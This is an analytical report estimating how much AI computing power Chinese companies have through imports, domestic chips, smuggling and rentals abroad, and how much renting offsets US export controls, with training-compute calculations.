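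A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The 16-bit reading fits ChinaTalk's count well, though it is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

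Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power also depend on how much smuggling is assumed. The comparisons in Epoch AI's smuggling report imply that legal imports and Chinese-made chips are equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, or just over 5% of the world total. Adding the report's median estimate of smuggled chips raises the share to 8% or 9%.

### Rented chips

ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented computing power "the mother of all uncertainties". The median is 1,026,000 H100e and the range is 600,000 to 1.8 million. It comes from another simulation, which worked in three steps:

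1. ChinaTalk listed the clusters abroad that reports link to Chinese companies and gave each a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow where the number of chips is public, as for INF Tech in Indonesia, and wide where it is not.
2. It added ranges for capacity that Chinese customers rent in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports.
3. It included a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered. This too was a range rather than a single number.

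The cluster Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor affects the result most, but no reliable chip count for it is public. The multiplier is also largely a guess. ChinaTalk calls neoclouds the least understood part of the market. Its researcher had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for chips, but did not know how many of the neoclouds had agreed.

The known deals with a reported or inferred number of chips cover less than half of ChinaTalk's median. They add up to between 320,000 and 470,000 H100e, including some capacity that operators have only planned. The rest of the median has to come from ByteDance's business with Oracle, other clusters of unknown size and undiscovered rentals.

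DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, at about 584,000 H100e, could fill most of that gap by itself. ChinaTalk's median is plausible, and may be too low, if Chinese companies rent the whole campus. If they rent only a small part, the total depends much more on rentals that nobody has found.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead estimated upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left 16 million. Removing the chips that leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers reduced the total to about 9 million.

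The computing power available to rent totals nine million H100e, but Chinese companies could use all of it only if nobody else rented any, which King does not consider likely. The lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from reported rentals. If those reports are accurate, King thinks the true figure is probably close to this limit.

The true number could be even lower than 670,000. ChinaTalk's range starts at 600,000 because its simulation allows for clusters smaller than the reports suggest.

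In October 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese companies would be renting 1.0 million H100e of computing power at the end of the year. This is almost the same as ChinaTalk's median estimate for April, although they have kept signing contracts since then. Tencent's lease from Oracle, for instance, became public in October. If both estimates were right, rentals would have barely grown in eight months. More likely, ChinaTalk's estimate was somewhat high or IFP's is somewhat low.

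The estimates from ChinaTalk, King and IFP are close but not independent, because all three probably draw on the same few press reports about South-East Asia. If journalists have missed a large part of the market, such as small neoclouds or data centres in the United States, all three estimates are likely to be too low.

### Estimating the total from demand

The four parts of ChinaTalk's estimate add up to 2.8 million H100e, with a stated 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The ends of this range are the sums of the four lower limits and the four upper limits. That range would be correct only if all four parts were too low or too high together. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and a range of about 2.3 to 4 million would be more realistic.

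ChinaTalk also approached the total from the other direction. A second researcher, Nick Corvino, estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and how many chips that would require. The two researchers did not compare results until both had finished, and Corvino too arrived at 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's calculation has five steps:

1. Inference for all Chinese AI services keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
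2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so training requires another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together, inference and training need at least 558,000 H100e.
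5. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, as many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

Several of the inputs are rough guesses. The largest part of inference is 50,000 H100e for business customers. ChinaTalk based this on OpenAI's figures for its heaviest business users, added guesses for other American providers and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the total. It put surveillance, military and industrial uses at 45,000 H100e, the estimate it is least confident in. Casual chatbot users add little, since 300 million of them need only about 1,000 H100e.

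The training figure starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raised this by half because it suspects Chinese developers understate their computing power, then estimated how many training runs other developers do. The total of 298 million chip-hours is enough for about 70 runs a year at the raised figure.

The last step, dividing by 20%, has by far the largest effect because it multiplies the result by five. ChinaTalk chose 20% based on conversations with experts and figures others had proposed, and considers 10% to 30% plausible. The total would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. That covers nearly the whole range of the chip count, so the two methods would have seemed consistent almost regardless of the true number.

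The last step also appears to count some idle chips twice. It divides the 558,000 from step four by 20%, which ChinaTalk defines as the share of chips doing any work at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy, and training keeps another 34,000 busy when averaged over a year. If those 271,000 are 20% of all chips, China has about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's result.

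The 20% seems too low to be the share of chips in service rather than the share in use, although that reading would allow the 2.8 million figure to stand. It would mean that four out of five chips were in transit, in storage or otherwise out of service during a shortage.

Whatever the total is, this method cannot show how much of it Chinese companies rent, because a chatbot needs the same amount of computing power in Beijing as in Johor. The 20% also describes chips a company has bought, some of which may not be installed yet, but a company that rents by the hour has little reason to pay for idle chips.

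### Forecasts for the end of 2026 and 2027

IFP's October 2026 estimate is the most recent for the country as a whole. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, gives IFP's figures for China's total as 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later. Rented computing power would make up 1.0 million of the first total and 2.8 million of the second. IFP assumed that earlier trends would continue, so its forecasts describe what might have happened without the US licensing rule of November 2026.

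IFP also estimates that Chinese companies rent about 24% of their computing power and get about 22% from smuggled chips. Of 4.6 million H100e, that is 1.1 million rented and 1.0 million smuggled. The rented figure differs slightly from the 1.0 million given elsewhere, probably because of rounding or slightly different dates. The smuggling figure is well above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 but close to the lower end of what 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips would provide.

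That leaves about 2.5 million H100e for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, compared with fewer than 1.4 million in ChinaTalk's count. If IFP's forecast is right, Huawei's output in 2026 can account for at most 400,000 of the difference. Other Chinese chipmakers and newly imported Nvidia chips would have to supply the rest, some 700,000 H100e. The H200s in Hong Kong would nearly fill the gap, but press accounts of IFP's estimate do not show whether it includes them. If it does, the 4.6 million overstates what Chinese companies could use.

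The forecast for 2027 depends on much faster growth in Chinese chip production. US-designed chips would provide about 65% of the computing power, according to ServerNews. Chinese chips would provide the other 35% of the 8.8 million H100e, or about 3.1 million, which is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for early 2026. Chinese chipmakers could reach that only if they got much more high-bandwidth memory.

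IFP also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. King compares the chips that each country owns and puts China's total in 2026 at less than 5% of America's.

ChinaTalk projected much higher totals for the end of 2026. It estimated that Chinese companies would need 5 million H100e if demand for inference doubled during the year and 22 million if it grew tenfold, though it considers the higher figure unlikely. These projections estimate how many chips the companies might want, but they can get only as many as they can import, make, smuggle or rent.

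### The estimates side by side

The estimates in the table cover different dates and different groups of chips. Subtracting King's figure for rented chips from IFP's total, for example, would mix a figure from May with a forecast for December. Figures are in H100e unless the table gives another unit.

| Source and date | What it counts | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
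| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Total, from counting chips | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Total, from demand | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million |
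| CNAS, June 2025 | Smuggled chips in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| King, May 2026 | Rented chips | About 670,000 | 670,000–9 million |
| IFP, October 2026, via 정 | Total at the end of 2026 | 4.6 million | Not reported |
| IFP, October 2026, via 정 | Rented chips at the end of 2026 | 1.0 million | Not reported |
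| IFP, October 2026, via 정 | Total at the end of 2027, on the earlier trend | 8.8 million | Not reported |
| IFP, October 2026, via 정 | Rented chips at the end of 2027, on the earlier trend | 2.8 million | Not reported |
| IFP, via Hudson Institute | Huawei's output in 2026 | Not reported | 155,000–400,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Roughly 1.1–2 million |

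## How much of the loss from export controls renting restores

Published estimates of the share of China's computing power that is rented range from 24% to more than 80%. Much of the spread comes from dividing by different totals, since estimates of the number of rented chips are fairly close, at about 670,000 to 1 million H100 equivalents. None of these percentages measures how much renting offsets the loss from export controls, because that depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have had without the controls.

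### Share, uplift and closure

Let R be rented compute and H be in-country compute, both in H100e. Three ratios describe the effect of renting:

- Share is R / (H + R), the rented part of all the computing power available to Chinese companies.
- Uplift is R / H, the amount that renting adds relative to what the companies have inside China.
- Closure is (1 − d)R / (C − H − dR), the part of the loss from controls that renting restores. C is the computing power Chinese companies would have had without controls, and d is the fraction of their rented compute that they would have replaced from other sources if they could not rent.

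ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports, Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips give an H of 1.816 million H100e, and its median for R is 1.026 million. The share is 1.026 / (1.816 + 1.026), or about 36%, and the uplift is 1.026 / 1.816, or about 56%. If H is right, ChinaTalk's range for R of 600,000 to 1.8 million puts the share between 25% and 50% and the uplift between 33% and 99%.

For the same set of chips, the uplift is always larger than the share, because the share's denominator also includes the rented chips. The uplift equals the share divided by one minus the share. IFP estimated in October 2026, as reported by 정, that Chinese companies rent 24% of their computing power, which is an uplift of 0.24 / 0.76, or about 32%.

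ChinaTalk's estimate of the uplift from renting is nearly twice IFP's, although both put rented compute (R) at about 1 million H100e. The uplifts differ because IFP's total of 4.6 million H100e for the end of 2026 leaves about 3.6 million inside China, double ChinaTalk's April figure. Some of that difference is growth during the year and some is disagreement about how many chips China has, so IFP's lower percentage is weak evidence that renting became less important.

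### Why published uplifts differ

In May 2026 King wrote that renting could already be increasing China's AI compute by "over 60%", based on 670,000 rented H100e. King also cited ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million, which would mean an increase of "at least 80%". Both percentages are well above the increases that ChinaTalk's own figures give.

Dividing the rented compute by the percentage increase gives the base that the increase is measured against. The first percentage implies a base of 670,000 / 0.6, or about 1.1 million H100e, and the second implies 1,026,000 / 0.8, or about 1.3 million. Both figures are upper limits because King wrote "over" and "at least", so a base of 1.1 million would fit both statements.

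A base of that size probably leaves out smuggled chips, because it matches what Epoch AI's figures imply for legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone. The table shows how much the choice of base matters.

| What the base includes | Base (H100e) | Uplift if R is 670,000 | Uplift if R is 1,026,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, from Epoch AI's comparison | 1.1 million | 61% | 93% |
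| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk | 1.36 million | 49% | 75% |
| The same plus smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 1.82 million | 37% | 56% |

The base should include smuggled chips because the aim here is to measure how much renting adds to the computing power Chinese developers can use, and a smuggled H100 trains models as well as a legal one. Leaving them out would measure how much renting would add if everyone obeyed the export controls. With smuggled chips included, the best reading of the evidence for early 2026 is that renting increases available computing power by roughly a third to a little over a half.

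### The part of the loss that renting restores

Closure compares rented chips with what the controls took away, rather than with what Chinese companies have, as uplift does. If the companies could not rent at all, they would still have H, and they would replace a fraction d of the missing rented compute, for example by smuggling more chips. Their shortfall compared with a world without controls would be C − H − dR.

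With renting, the shortfall is C − H − R, so renting reduces it by (1 − d)R. The closure is that reduction divided by the shortfall without renting.

H rounds to 1.8 million and R to 1.0 million. If C is 4 million and d is zero, Chinese companies would be 2.2 million H100e short without renting. Renting would restore 1.0 million of this, or 45%.

If d is 0.25, companies that lost their rented chips would find 250,000 H100e elsewhere, so their shortfall without renting would be only 1.95 million. The net gain from renting would then be 750,000, and closure would fall to 38%.

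| C (H100e) | C as a share of AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | Shortfall without renting, if d is 0 | Closure if d is 0 | Closure if d is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 15% | 1.2 million | 83% | 79% |
| 4 million | 20% | 2.2 million | 45% | 38% |
| 6 million | 30% | 4.2 million | 24% | 19% |

The value of d is probably above zero. Demand for smuggled chips rose after the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, which suggests that companies cut off from one source look for another. Huawei could not have replaced much, because it was already short of memory chips. But a moderate error in d changes closure by only a few percentage points, while varying C changes it from 83% to 24%.

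Closure also depends heavily on the estimate of R. With C at 4 million and d at zero, closure is 27% at ChinaTalk's lower limit for rented compute and 82% at its upper limit.

### What Chinese companies would have had without controls

Nobody can observe C, because it depends on what would have happened without export controls. It should cover all the chips Chinese companies would have used, including those they would have rented abroad anyway to serve foreign customers. It should also allow for lower sales of Huawei's chips, since many of its customers would have bought from Nvidia instead.

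C is unlikely to be much below 2.8 million H100e, the sum of H and R, because a lower value would mean that the controls had increased Chinese companies' computing power. That is conceivable if the controls led China to make many more chips, but Chinese-made chips are a third of ChinaTalk's total, and some of them would have been made anyway.

Chinese purchases of the H20 offer one way to estimate C. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million of these weakened chips, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. If Chinese customers had bought the same number of H100s instead, H would have been about 1.3 million higher, at 3.1 million.

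An H100 costs more than an H20, so the same budgets would have bought fewer of them, and buyers would have had less use for smuggled and Chinese-made chips. But by 2025 they could have bought Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100e. These corrections change the estimate in opposite directions, and the calculation shows only that China could have reached a C of around 3 million without buying more Nvidia chips than it did.

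Chinese buyers' share of the market before October 2022, when Nvidia sold them the same A100 as everyone else, is not a reliable guide to the share they would have without export controls. The number of chips sold to China is uncertain, and the market has changed too much since then. ChinaTalk's count of about 198,000 A100s amounts to 62,000 H100e, while companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025.

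Chinese companies owned just over 5% of that 20 million, not counting smuggled or rented chips, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The controls could explain the fall, but so could American companies increasing their spending faster than Chinese ones. Including smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies had the use of about 14%. A C of 6 million would be 30% of the world total, more than the quarter held by Google, the largest single owner.

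A value that high is hard to believe given Chinese developers' budgets. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, and the four largest American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in one year. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' lack of computing power, especially at start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls.

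The hardware for ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would cost about $70,000 per Blackwell chip. At that price, increasing Chinese companies' computing power from 2.8 million H100e to 4 million would cost about $34 billion, nearly two years of Alibaba's AI budget. Increasing it to 6 million would cost about $90 billion, or five years of that budget. Without controls, the companies could have put the money they now spend on rentals, Huawei chips and marked-up smuggled servers towards these purchases. Alibaba also set its budget with the controls in place and might have spent more if it could have bought the best chips.

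Chinese officials have held back imports of the H200, even though the US allows them, to reduce dependence on American technology. If they would have held back imports without US controls too, C is lower and closure is higher. But the controls may be the main reason China worries about this dependence, in which case it would have restricted imports less without them.

A C of 3 to 5 million H100e for early 2026 fits the purchases and budgets better than 6 million does. Based on ChinaTalk's median for rented compute, renting restored about four fifths of the loss if C was 3 million, about half if it was just under 4 million, and 31% if it was 5 million.

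### Comparison with American developers

All the chips inside China had about as much computing power as OpenAI alone was using. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

That estimate is better supported than any estimate for China. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling and the power each needs in a server. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e.

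Anthropic had more than 1 million H100e and xAI perhaps 600,000 to 700,000, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chinese companies thus rented about as much computing power abroad as Anthropic had. Including the chips inside China, the Chinese total was roughly equal to that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

But those two companies each use their chips for a single line of models, while China's total is shared among dozens of developers and also used for surveillance, video recommendations and other work. The Chinese total also includes chips that buyers may not have installed yet, whereas OpenAI's figure covers capacity in use. The largest reported Chinese rental, Tencent's lease of about 100,000 chips from Oracle, equals 6% to 14% of OpenAI's computing power.

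The gap is much wider for the two countries as a whole. King projects that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, which is an American lead of more than twenty to one. Because China starts from such a low base, a 60% uplift would still leave China below 8%, and the American lead would still be more than twelve to one.

The American companies are also growing faster. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. That would give OpenAI around 7 million H100e by the end of that year, compared with the 4.6 million that IFP estimates for all of China, including rented chips.

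### How the offset changes over time

In IFP's forecast for 2027, rented compute grows much faster than the number of chips inside China. The forecast does not account for the November 2026 licensing rule, so it shows what renting might have contributed without that rule.

| IFP estimate | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (H100e) | 4.6 million | 8.8 million | +4.2 million |
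| Rented, R | 1.0 million | 2.8 million | +1.8 million |
| In-country, H | 3.6 million | 6.0 million | +2.4 million |
| Share | 22% | 32% | |
| Uplift | 28% | 47% | |

Renting supplies 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China adds during 2027, or 43%. If rented compute stayed at 1.0 million and companies found no replacement, China's total would grow by about half that year instead of nearly doubling. IFP's own breakdown puts the rented share of China's 2026 total at 24% rather than 22%.

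The forecast may understate the uplift, because it includes about 3.1 million H100e of Chinese-made chips, going by the breakdown in ServerNews. If Chinese companies made only half of that, H would be about 4.5 million, and renting 2.8 million would add 63%.

Closure probably fell during 2026, even though Chinese companies kept signing rental contracts. With R still at 1.0 million and H at IFP's 3.6 million, closure would stay at 45% only if C had grown from 4 million to 5.8 million, which is also a 45% increase. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI computing power to roughly triple over the same period. With free access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would probably have increased their stock by more than 45%, though their budgets make a tripling unlikely.

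### When renting matters more and when it matters less

Renting chips abroad gives Chinese developers more uplift when Chinese chipmakers do badly, and there are good reasons to expect that they will. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because Nvidia's chips keep improving. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make.

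Making more chips would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate. Even so, the computing power Huawei produces would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is increasing both the number and the speed of its chips.

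The chips Huawei has already made may also perform worse than their specifications suggest. ChinaTalk counts them as about 700,000 H100e. If they deliver only half of that, H is about 1.47 million, and the uplift from renting rises from 56% to 70%.

The uplift from renting also grows when cloud companies abroad install newer chips. A company that replaces 100,000 H100s with the same number of Blackwell B200s gives its customers another 150,000 H100e. King noted that before the November 2026 rule, a Chinese customer could rent any amount of this computing power, and the same would have applied to Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Data centers inside China can't upgrade in the same way while the controls bar both generations.

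Large imports of the H200 would reduce the uplift. If the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong reached mainland companies, ChinaTalk's H would rise to about 2.4 million and the uplift would drop to 42%. The effect could be greater for a single developer. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek on a par with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March, and that 100,000 could in theory let it serve more than 800 million users a month.

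Importing 600,000 H200s would raise closure, however, because it would shrink the shortfall that renting has to fill. With C at 4 million and d at zero, closure would rise from 45% to 63%, even though the rented chips would do no more work than before. But a company that can import H200s can also replace lost rentals more easily, which raises d. If d rose to 0.5, closure would fall back to 45%. Uplift is therefore the better guide to how much Chinese companies gain from renting, and closure figures should be reported with the values of H, C and d used to calculate them.

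The pace of Chinese chip production could matter most by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two US policies. The first lets Chinese firms rent through American hyperscalers. The second strictly controls renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports.

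The strict policy increases the American lead in computing power in 2027 from six times to twelve times. If the US total is the same in both cases, then without that policy, renting, smuggling and H200 imports together would supply half of Chinese firms' computing power. IFP's figures are similar, with 24% rented and 22% smuggled at the end of 2026.

If Chinese chip production grows slowly, the US lead in computing power in 2030 would be seventeenfold under the strict policy and fivefold under the permissive one. Access to American chips would therefore give Chinese firms about 3.4 times as much computing power as they would have without it. If production grows quickly, the lead would be fivefold under the strict policy and threefold under the permissive one, and access would give them only about 1.7 times as much. These ratios include H200 imports, so they overstate what renting alone would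 add.

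## What rented chips can be used for

Chinese companies can use rented chips for nearly everything they would use their own chips for, including training very large models. Some of the clusters they have rented or plan to rent are big enough to train, in less than three months, a model the size of most of those Anthropic released in 2026. Chinese data rules keep some work in China, mainly work that uses the personal data of people there.

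### How much training a cluster can do

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. The amount a cluster can do is:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

A B200 can do about 2.25 quadrillion (2.25 × 10¹⁵) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is half its 8-bit speed, but many developers train with 16-bit numbers because they are more precise. If the cluster achieves 40% of its peak speed and runs for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each chip does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 7 × 10²¹, operations (FLOP).

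The result is proportional to utilisation, so at 30% the same chip would do 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table assumes 40% utilisation for some of the known deals. It treats each deal as a single linked cluster and counts INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s.

| Customer and operator | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesian data centre | 2,300 Blackwells | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 560 |
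| Tencent, Nscale (planned) | 6,000 B300s | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 190 |
| Alibaba, Megaspeed (inferred) | 18,000 H200s | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Tencent, a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 86 |
| Alibaba, Megaspeed (inferred) | 17,928 B300s | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 65 |
| ByteDance, Aolani (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 36 |

### How much training a leading model takes

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million hours of H800 time. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per token (a fragment of a word) for each parameter the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

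Those two figures can also be used to check the 40% assumption. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 2.788 million hours at full speed would have produced 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek achieved about a third of that. It did much of the work with faster 8-bit numbers, and its utilisation was about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. A B200 cluster with the same 16-bit utilisation as DeepSeek's would take about a fifth longer than the table suggests.

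At 40% utilisation, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could repeat the V3 run in 18 days. Other leading Chinese models of 2025 took similar amounts of compute to train. By the same rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest of Alibaba's first Qwen3 models about 4.8 × 10²⁴, so the same cluster could have trained either in under a month.

American developers use more training compute, though less than most outsiders had assumed. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP, as its chief science officer Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of these were the most capable models in the world when they came out. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure covers all stages of training.

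This disclosure bears on whether small rentals matter. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a leading model (adjust it for a particular purpose once it is finished), but "orders of magnitude fewer" (each order is a factor of ten) than training a new one requires. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs about 14,000 B200s, only six times as many as INF Tech has. The company could finish that run in about a year and a half with the 2,300 chips it has.

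Tan's statement may be true of the largest models. Anthropic's figure covers "most" of its models, and the exceptions probably include the biggest. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Over 90 days, the first run would need about 43,000 B200s, or 19 times INF Tech's cluster, and the second about 214,000, or 93 times the cluster. Nesov infers his compute estimates from prices, hardware and published training curves, and he revised some earlier guesses downwards after Anthropic's disclosure.

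A Chinese developer would probably also need more computing power than Anthropic to make an equally capable model. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Some smaller Claude models may also get part of their ability from a larger one. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. If so, the computing power needed to make Opus 4.8 includes some of what Anthropic used to train the larger model.

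If a Chinese company needed three times as much compute as Anthropic, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 43,000 B200s running for 90 days. No rental in the table is that large, but ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster could do it in about 107 days. To match a model like most of Anthropic's, INF Tech's cluster would therefore need to be between 6 and 20 times as large, while the largest rentals are about the right size.

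### Why one training run is only part of the need

DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours cover only the final run, not the earlier research or the smaller test runs, called ablations, in which developers change one part of a design to see whether it helps. ChinaTalk includes allowances for ablations and failed experiments in its estimate of how much training the large Chinese developers do. It also adds 50 million H100e-hours a year for research on new designs and training methods, enough for 18 more runs the size of V3's.

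A single training run would cost a small fraction of a leading developer's computing budget. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 million B300 chip-hours, or roughly $215 million at the late-October price of $7.72 an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The run would cost about 2% of that, although Anthropic's spending also covers the chips that serve its customers.

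When the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since added other steps that use a lot of compute, such as generating artificial training data and running reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program that passes a test, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

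These later stages can greatly improve a model without more pre-training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pre-training result. The companies measured pre-training on different data and the tests used different settings, so comparisons between companies are less reliable than those among the Claude models.

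More compute for experiments also speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the mechanism: researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and the computing power is useless without ideas to test. One way to express this is a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

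The formula converts the uplift from renting, about a third to a little over a half in early 2026, into a rough gain in research speed. If Chinese developers' research compute rose by the same proportion with no change in staff, they would make progress 14–22% faster. A developer that lost half its research compute would slow down by 27%.

By that formula, Moonshot's progress would halve only if it lost nearly four fifths of its research compute. The company expects its major releases to take at least twice as long without overseas chips, so it may depend on rentals even more than that forecast first suggests. But the formula probably understates the delay from a given loss, because a release also needs a final training run, which takes longer in direct proportion to the chips lost.

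ChinaTalk estimates that inference accounts for more than three quarters of the minimum number of chips that Chinese companies need. OpenAI has around 200 business customers that each use more than 1 trillion tokens a year. An H100e produces about 0.8 million tokens an hour, so serving one customer at that level would take about 260 H100e, allowing for chips that sit idle when demand is low. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan could serve about 150 such customers or finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every three months, but not both at once.

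### Why the size of a cluster matters

The roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent could in principle do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, enough for 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. The companies could not use all of those chips for a single run 30 times as large, because the chips are in different buildings and often different countries.

During training, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then exchange and combine their results to update their copies of the model before the next step, so a slow connection between groups delays every chip.

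Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 15,000 B200s would take about one second of arithmetic per step. DeepSeek processed up to 63 million tokens in each step of V3's training, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, including those it does not use for a given token. At two bytes per parameter, the changes to them amount to 1.3 terabytes per step.

This is manageable inside one cluster because each chip typically has its own network connection of about 400 gigabits per second. If the cluster were split between two sites joined by a link of 1,000 gigabits per second, sending 1.3 terabytes from one site to the other would take about 11 seconds, so the chips would be idle for most of the run. Two clusters of 7,500 chips connected this way would finish later than one of them working alone.

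Developers can reduce the problem by building much faster links between sites, compressing the data or exchanging it less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but it owned the chips and the network between them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained small language models while communicating 500 times less often than usual. If that worked equally well for a model the size of V3, the 11-second delay would come only once every 500 steps and hardly matter. A company renting from several operators would still have to make the method work on different machines that the company doesn't control.

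Tan notes that a developer can also hide how much computing power it is using by splitting a large run across several clusters, which would complicate any rule that applies only above a certain size.

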